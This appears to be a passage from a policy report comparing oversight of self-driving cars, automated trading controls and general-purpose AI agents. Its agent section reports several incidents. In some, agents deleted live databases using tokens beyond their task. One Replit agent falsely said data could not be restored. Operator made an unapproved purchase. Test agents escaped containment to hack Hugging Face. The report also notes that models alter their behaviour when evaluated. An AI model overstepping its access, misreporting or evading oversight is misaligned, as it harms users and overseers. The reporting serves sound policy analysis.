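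On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo could still serve city streets. It soon stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

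Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no final fix for that problem at the end of November, so it kept the cars off freeways. It had responded similarly in May, when it recalled 3,791 cars that might drive into water on faster roads. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo first tightened its weather limits and revised its maps while engineers worked on the software.

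### Fast remedies and proven ones

| Remedy | Time taken | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot update | 28 months from the first inquiry to the recall | 20 crashes in updated cars by April 2024 |
| Suspension of Cruise's permits | 22 days from the crash | Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide |
| Waymo's school-bus update | 8 weeks from the first known error to the last car | Most of the incidents known to NHTSA |
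| Waymo's June freeway update | 11 weeks from the first incident to the last car | 11 more incidents in closed lanes |
| California's freeway ban | 2 days from the latest incident | Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market |

An update can reach a whole fleet in less than two weeks, far faster than most medical device recalls. But the earlier estimate of harm before correction has to include all harm until a correction works, however soon the company installs one. Banning the cars from freeways keeps them out of freeway construction zones without anyone having to show that an update works, but passengers lose a service that may be safer than driving themselves.

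The California order also requires Waymo to show that its correction works before returning to the freeway. In a federal recall, the company installs its update and keeps operating, and NHTSA must gather evidence if it thinks the update failed.

Checking an update can be quick if the fault is common. Waymo received 12 school-bus citations in roughly 36 school days over about seven weeks, or about one every three school days. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of no citations in the next nine school days would have been about 5%. Two school weeks without a citation in cities with cameras on their buses would therefore have been good evidence that the update helped. A regulator could have asked Waymo to avoid driving during school buses' working hours until then. For a fault that appears once a year, the same test would take three years, so a company would have to rely more on simulation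 and closed tracks.

### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo and is very favourable. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The second figure matches Waymo's statement, in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), that its cars have a twelfth as many such crashes as human drivers. Rivers reports that the company has more recently put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

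These are a company's figures about its own product, but outsiders can check much of the work. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so other researchers can calculate the crash rates. It is harder to estimate how often people would crash on the same streets, because many drivers never report minor crashes. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo avoided this problem by comparing liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would be expected to have.

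Only enormous errors in the human estimates could reverse results like these, so delay does harm. Suppose that human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over 100 million miles, and that Waymo's cars have three. At two million miles a week, each year of delay would mean about 17 more serious crashes. No one was hurt in the school-bus incidents covered by the 2025 recall, so keeping Waymo off the road until its cars handled every bus correctly would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented.

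The evidence on deaths is thinner because they are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate. At two million miles a week, this would take almost two and a half years. A fleet ten times as large could do it in three months, but any hidden fault would endanger ten times as many people.

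Waymo's safety record is not evidence that other companies' vehicles are safe, because it covers particular software on particular roads. The 56.7 million miles in that record did not test the freeway service that California stopped in 2026. Autopilot is a different kind of product, since its safety depends on whether the driver is paying attention.

Larger fleets will put more pressure on these arrangements. In October 2026 Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to increase its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At that size, a fault as frequent as the one with school buses would cause about five times as many incidents before Waymo corrected it. A company can reduce that risk by sending each release to a small part of the fleet first. The August 2025 release took almost a month to reach most cars, but the first known error came after that.

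### Federal law in late 2026

Self-certification now extends to cars with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that its Cybercabs, which lack all three, met all applicable federal standards, and it began commercial service with a few of them in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the data behind this claim, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and Tesla plans to expand the service gradually.

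A maker whose vehicle does not meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Amazon's Zoox, whose driverless taxis also lack a steering wheel, applied for one so it could charge passengers. By the end of July 2026 it had approval to offer paid rides in vehicles without human controls, according to a headline beside Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces US Auto Safety Probe Over Risk of Suspension Failure* (2026).

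Exemptions involve a review before paid service begins, and the law has traditionally limited them to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. Self-certification has no such review or limit, so a company has a strong reason to argue that its car already complies. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, proposed raising the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles. It would also require companies to prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the driving system is safe enough for its intended use.

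Federal law prevents states from setting their own design standards for car features that a federal standard covers, but states may still decide whether and where driverless cars operate. The resulting oversight is uneven. California could take Waymo off its freeways within two days of an incident, while the school district in Austin could only write letters. If NHTSA decides that Tesla was wrong about the Cybercab, the likely remedy is a recall of cars that are already carrying passengers, and adding the missing brake pedal would require physical changes rather than a software update.

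## Automated trading: limits on what software may do

American financial regulators set limits on automated trading software before anything goes wrong. Brokers must check each order before it reaches an exchange, and exchanges must block trades at prices far from recent ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, does not approve the programs that buy and sell shares. California took a similar approach after problems with Waymo's cars, barring them from its freeways without first working out how to fix the software.

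### Checks before an order leaves the broker

By 2010 many brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. Some brokers ran no checks on these orders, a practice known as naked access, and might not know what their customers were trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it enters orders worth $720 million.

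That document introduced the market access rule, which ended naked access. Before an order leaves, the broker's system must block it if it would

- take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance,
- appear to be a mistake, for example because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order, or
- break a trading rule that applies before an order is entered.

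The broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's promise to be careful, but it may assign some checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the checks work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The same requirements apply when the broker trades with its own money.

The faulty program in the SEC's example enters $6 million of orders a second, so a $60 million limit would stop it after ten seconds. The harm then depends much more on the size of the limit than on how quickly someone notices the fault. The SEC lets each broker choose its own limits, presumably because an amount that is trivial for a large bank could ruin a small firm.

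### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, failed on 1 August 2012, when the rule was already in force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault began with old code in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone activated the function after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

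In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. Installing in stages often exposes a fault while it is still small, but it could not expose this one because the orders that carried the flag did not arrive until the exchange's program began.

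At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff saw a large position building but could not quickly find its source, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but those servers still had the old code and began running Power Peg too.

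Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. Other investors therefore also traded at distorted prices, and some gained while others lost.

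### What Knight's controls lacked

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic blocking of orders that would exceed capital limits | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, with no link to the system that sent orders |
| Automatic blocking of mistaken or duplicate orders | Checks on orders entering the router, but no comparison with the orders leaving it |
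| Regular review of whether the controls worked | Reviews that did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Certification by the chief executive that the controls complied | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

If the $2 million limit had been automatic, it would have prevented most of Knight's loss. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, and it lost about 7% of that. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have cost it around $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent. Instead, Knight relied on a person watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC had required automatic capital limits since 30 November 2011, eight months before the failure.

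Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The chief executive's certificate did not help either. It was misworded because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error.

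Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC (2013)). Knight failed to prevent the error even though it had a strong financial reason to do so, since the losses fell on the firm rather than its customers. The rule relied on the firm to check its own limits. An outside examiner could have found the main gap without understanding the router's code, by sending an order over the limit in a test system to see whether anything blocked it.

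### The flash crash and price bands

A broker's checks cover only its own orders, so they cannot stop a crash that many firms' orders cause together. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the crash began when a program started selling 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program was set to sell a fixed percentage of recent trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster.

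At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal, although far fewer orders were waiting than before. The futures began to recover, but many individual stocks had no such safeguard and kept falling. Some firms' trading systems had shut down, and their staff had to decide whether the prices they saw were real.

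After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. For a share that had been worth $40, they would cancel a sale at $16, but someone who had sold at $17 had to accept the loss. FOW puts the total at more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. (In early testimony, the SEC counted 286.)

The possibility that exchanges would cancel trades had made the crash harder to stop. A firm that buys a falling share often sells something similar to limit its risk. If an exchange then cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only the sale. Traders told investigators that they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading.

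Regulators therefore tried to prevent extreme trades instead of undoing them. At first they paused trading in a stock after its price had moved too far. In May 2012 the SEC approved price bands, along with updated rules for halting the whole market, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*. The bands took effect in April 2013.

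The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how they work (LULD stands for limit up-limit down, the mechanism's official name). For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade no more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the band is 10%, and it is wider for very cheap shares. Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take up those shares or the sellers withdraw, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange pauses the stock for five minutes and reopens it with an auction. Because the band moves with the average price, a company that announces terrible news can still lose half its value, but the price falls in steps.

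Price bands, which protect the market from extreme prices, would probably not have prevented Knight's losses. Most of the 154 stocks it traded that morning did not move by 10%, and a firm can lose a fortune through millions of trades at fairly ordinary prices. Capital limits protect a firm from losses caused by its own software.

### How well the limits have worked

The SEC ran the price bands as a pilot for six years, extending it six times, before making them permanent. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) sets out the evidence. Its economists found that the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings compared with the earlier pauses, though the result depended on the method. The exchanges found that stocks less often had six or more cancelled trades in a day. Over 90% of the countdowns ended within five seconds.

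However, Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares than under the earlier system. The SEC attributed this at least partly to inaccurate starting prices for stocks that had not traded at the opening, a problem the exchanges later corrected. All these comparisons are between different periods, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the bands from the effect of changes in market volatility.

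The bands also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, after prices plunged at the opening, they set off nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 securities. A stock would reopen at a poor price, hit its band and pause again. In 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so that trading could resume only after an auction on the stock's main exchange. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price, the exchange extends the auction and allows a wider range of prices.

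Pauses are now routine. In 2025, about 11% of the 97,195 countdowns led to a pause, an average of 43 a day. LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* lists no clearly erroneous trades for the last quarter of 2024, but no crash like the one in 2010 tested the bands in those months.

A long-standing worry about trading halts is that they encourage the panic they are meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck, which pushes prices towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted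 to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry, though prices might have fallen anyway.

The American market-wide halts have a better record. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, each time for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, and the exchanges concluded in a review that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. A 13% fall triggers the next halt, and only a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Traders also have less to fear from a five-minute pause in one stock than from being unable to trade for the rest of the day.

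Later cases against brokers show that automatic limits are not enough if they are too loose. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million under the market access rule after its mistaken orders had disrupted trading at least 15 times. Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock that typically traded about 79,000 shares a day.

A British case shows that hard limits can stop errors that warnings do not. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up window containing 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible. A hard limit immediately blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a program that sold the shares gradually, and the trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

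There is no way to calculate from these cases what share of serious mistakes gets past the checks, because the public rarely hears about the mistaken orders that brokers' systems block.

### New hours, temporary limits

American exchanges were due to start overnight trading late on 6 December 2026, mainly to serve investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so a single mistaken order can move prices further. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) accepts a simple set of temporary price bands for these hours while the exchanges gather data for a permanent design.

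The overnight bands are generally 20% wide on each side, stay fixed all night and do not trigger automatic pauses. A stock's main exchange can halt trading in it if necessary, and the halt lasts until the overnight session ends. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges acknowledge that the bands could stop prices from fully reflecting news, but consider this a reasonable tradeoff when so few people are trading.

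The bands offer little protection for cheap shares. They must extend at least $3 from the reference price for any share worth $1 or more, so a $5 share could fall to $2, a 60% loss, without leaving its band. The approval order also sets no deadline for replacing the temporary design with the permanent one, so the exchanges could keep the weaker protection for years, much as makers of provisionally approved drugs have delayed their trials.

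### Why limits suit trading

These limits are practical partly because every order on a stock exchange has to pass through a broker, so regulators can put the checks in one place and hold a known firm responsible for them. An order is also a short, standard message that states what to buy or sell, how much and at what price, so a computer can compare it with a limit almost instantly. Checking an AI agent's actions across email, files and payment systems is much harder.

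Financial exposure is easy to measure too. Shares have a market price throughout the trading day, so a broker can add up its positions and stop trading when the total is too high. A hospital cannot set a similar limit on missed diagnoses, because it does not know about them when they happen.

A five-minute trading halt seldom does much harm to investors waiting to sell, although it can hurt those who urgently need the money. Exchanges can also reverse some trades, but only as a last resort. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to absorb the rest of its losses.

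Even in trading, limits of this kind catch only large or obvious errors. A program that consistently gets its customers a price 0.1% worse than they could have had elsewhere would pass every check. On $10 billion of trades a year, it would cost them $10 million.

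## General-purpose AI agents: adoption, failures and present rules

Unlike orders for shares, the actions of general-purpose AI agents do not pass through a single checkpoint. One agent may edit a company's files, write to its customers and pay its suppliers, each through a different system, and the company usually decides which systems the agent can access.

### Who uses agents, and how closely they watch

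In McKinsey's global survey of mid-2025, 23% of almost 2,000 respondents said their organization was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one part of the business. Another 39% said their organization was experimenting with agents. In any single function, such as IT or marketing, no more than 10% said their organization had got past experiments. These figures are self-reported. They are also more than a year old, so actual use is probably much higher now.

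Usage records show more clearly how much freedom people give agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software development made up nearly half of the agent activity on its platform for developers. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening, which works only if they can react before the damage occurs.

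OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users on record. In October 2026 the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, though the cost to OpenAI is presumably lower. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few people at OpenAI ran many agents at once while most used them sparingly.

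### Success on average and success every time

The agents these researchers value complete fewer than half of longer tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

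High demand for such an agent makes sense if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. At a 46% success rate, delegating the task saves an average of 0.46 × 180 − 20, or about 63 minutes. Delegating would save time at any success rate above about 11%. But the calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. Neither assumption is safe when an agent handles refunds or a live database.

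eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months before OpenAI's September update, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore succeeded more than twice as often with occasional help as they did alone. A company that buys an agent for its record under expert supervision and then runs it unsupervised should expect much worse results.

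An average of 46% also does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured this by running customer-service agents eight times on each task. A then-leading agent succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but completed fewer than 25% of the tasks all eight times. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. That agent is long obsolete, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose far more slowly than accuracy up to mid-2026, which suggests that a gap remains.

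The best-known measure of progress in agents is an average too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined an agent's time horizon as how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. This horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. At a required success rate of 80%, horizons were roughly a fifth as long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds that most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for other kinds of work probably vary by several orders of magnitude, so a buyer who wants an agent for bookkeeping can infer little from the published ones.

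### When deployed agents went wrong

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent, built into the editor Cursor and running on an Anthropic model, had deleted the company's live database. The agent was working on a test version of the product when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to much more.

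The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's system carried out the command without asking anyone to confirm it. Some rental firms, which had never chosen to use an agent, had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings until Railway recovered the data.

A written instruction might not have helped. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, told an agent on the coding platform Replit to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database anyway. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. Replit offered a refund and began to separate test databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the agent does.

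Amazon's cloud business had a similar failure in December 2025. The Financial Times reported the following February that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. A tool that shows customers their cloud spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer had wider permissions than intended, and said that any developer tool could have caused the same outage. The point about permissions is fair, but most tools do not choose to delete the environment, and Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review such access.

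Agents have also spent money without approval. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, with the card stored in his grocery account. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The loss was small, but the same fault in an agent with access to a company's purchasing account could cost far more.

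In all four cases the agent had broader technical permissions than the job required, and the size of the loss depended on whether someone could reverse the action. These cases cannot show how often agents fail. They became public because they were dramatic or because the victim had an audience, and nobody has counted the uses that went well.

The most serious agent failure of 2026 happened during testing, before deployment. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the environment where OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed containment failures of their own, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Premarket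 review and postmarket surveillance are both organized around the sale of a product, but these agents caused harm before there was a product.

### How an agent differs from a cleared device

| | Cleared medical device | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An intended use stated by the maker | Whatever the user asks for |
| Changes | A new submission or an authorized plan for significant changes | The developer can replace the model at any time |
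| Who runs it | Mostly hospitals and clinics | Any company or person with an account |
| Access to other systems | Largely fixed by the design | Set by each user |
| Spread of a fault | Usually one product line | Every product built on the same model, at once |

Reviewers of a 510(k) submission first ask whether the product has the same intended use as an earlier device. That question has no useful answer for an agent, because any purpose a developer could state, such as "office work", would cover thousands of tasks with very different risks. Mirto and colleagues describe the same difficulty for engineers. Testers normally check a product against a specification, but goals such as "escalate appropriately" or "use tools safely" depend too much on context to serve as one.

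They also point out that failures often arise from how an agent's parts work together. At PocketOS, the model, the editor, the token and the backup system each contributed to the loss. Testing any one of them might have found nothing wrong, and no single company had designed the combination. For AI devices, the FDA has raised the idea of testing the finished product as people will use it. That idea is harder to apply when each customer assembles a different product.

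Another weakness of testing is that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes. This problem did not arise in device law, because a hip implant, for example, wears at the same rate whether or not it is being tested.

Some of the differences help regulators. Software can log every action an agent performs, whereas an artificial hip keeps no record of its owner's steps. Because most leading models run on their developers' computers, a developer can correct or withdraw a model for all its users within hours.

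### The rules in force

Few of the present rules were written for agents, and most apply only to the developers of the largest models.

| Rule | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
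| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models assess risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| NIST standards for agents | None yet, and use will be voluntary | In development |
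| Singapore's framework for agents | None, as the advice is voluntary | Published in January 2026 |

**California.** SB 53 also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm must generally be catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of OpenAI's part because the company chose to disclose it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during development.

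With no suitable AI law to use, state officials turned to general laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a group of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which long predate AI agents, and alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. No court has yet ruled on these claims. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence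 and change its practices, but only after the harm has occurred, and usually after years of argument.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to device law. Once its high-risk rules apply, the provider of a system that screens job applicants, for example, will need a plan for monitoring it in use and will have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths. Companies that use the system will have to keep its logs for at least six months and assign people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

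The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose, so a general-purpose agent may not count as high-risk when its developer sells it. If a customer then uses it to reject job applicants, the Act can treat that customer as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. This closes a loophole, but it may put the heaviest obligations on a small firm that cannot inspect the model or prevent its developer from changing it.

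**Standards and guidance.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agents in February 2026. Its early work covers security and how a computer system should identify an agent and decide what it may do. The PocketOS case illustrates the second problem. Singapore's voluntary framework, published the month before, advises companies to limit an agent's access and autonomy before they use it, keep named people accountable, add technical controls, and train the people who work with it. If PocketOS or Railway had followed the advice about access, the agent probably could not have deleted the database.

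None of these AI rules would have required anyone to report the four incidents above, though other laws sometimes require a report. Under European data protection law, for instance, a company may have to report the accidental destruction of personal data within 72 hours. But the report would go to a privacy regulator and would not have to name the model involved, so no official could tell if the same model had deleted databases at ten companies.

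### How the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models

The strongest government action against an AI product so far began with concerns about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told security agencies to develop a classified test of such abilities. The government then asks developers whose models cross the test's secret threshold to give it access for up to 30 days before release, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains. Participation is voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets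 this clause as a rejection of an FDA for AI.

Ten days later the government forced two Anthropic models off the market. One of them, Fable 5, was a version of Mythos for general use that Anthropic had released three days before, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

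The two sides disagree about what was wrong. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic described a narrow workaround that revealed a few minor software weaknesses, which it said the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to decide who is right.

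The legal basis was also uncertain. The department did not publish it, but Rozenshtein thinks it was probably export control law, which lets officials impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter. Congress designed these controls for goods and technical information that leave the country. When a foreign customer uses Fable, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the customer receives only its answers. The government has not traditionally treated such remote use as an export, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend the law to some of it. Another reason for doubt, given in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that the answers that might contain controlled information do not exist until someone asks for them.

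The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity. The company has said little about what it changed in the models.

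On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August, weeks after first using it. *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (2026) reports that the framework excludes models that anyone can download.

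The White House has declined to publish the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, lists basic points that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. A columnist at Semafor suspects there is little to hide yet because methods for testing these models are so immature. That may well be right, but developers still cannot prepare for a test without knowing its threshold.

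Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Rinehart, who writes for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, reaches much the same conclusion. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without a statute, and that courts would quickly block one. But a court can act only if a company sues, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to accept a two-week delay instead.

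### Was it a recall?

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) uses the word "recall" in its title. The order had the main effect of a recall, since it removed a product that customers were already using. It took effect far faster than most device recalls. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable the same evening, whereas hospitals could keep using the silicone breathing tubes for almost two years after their recall became Class I.

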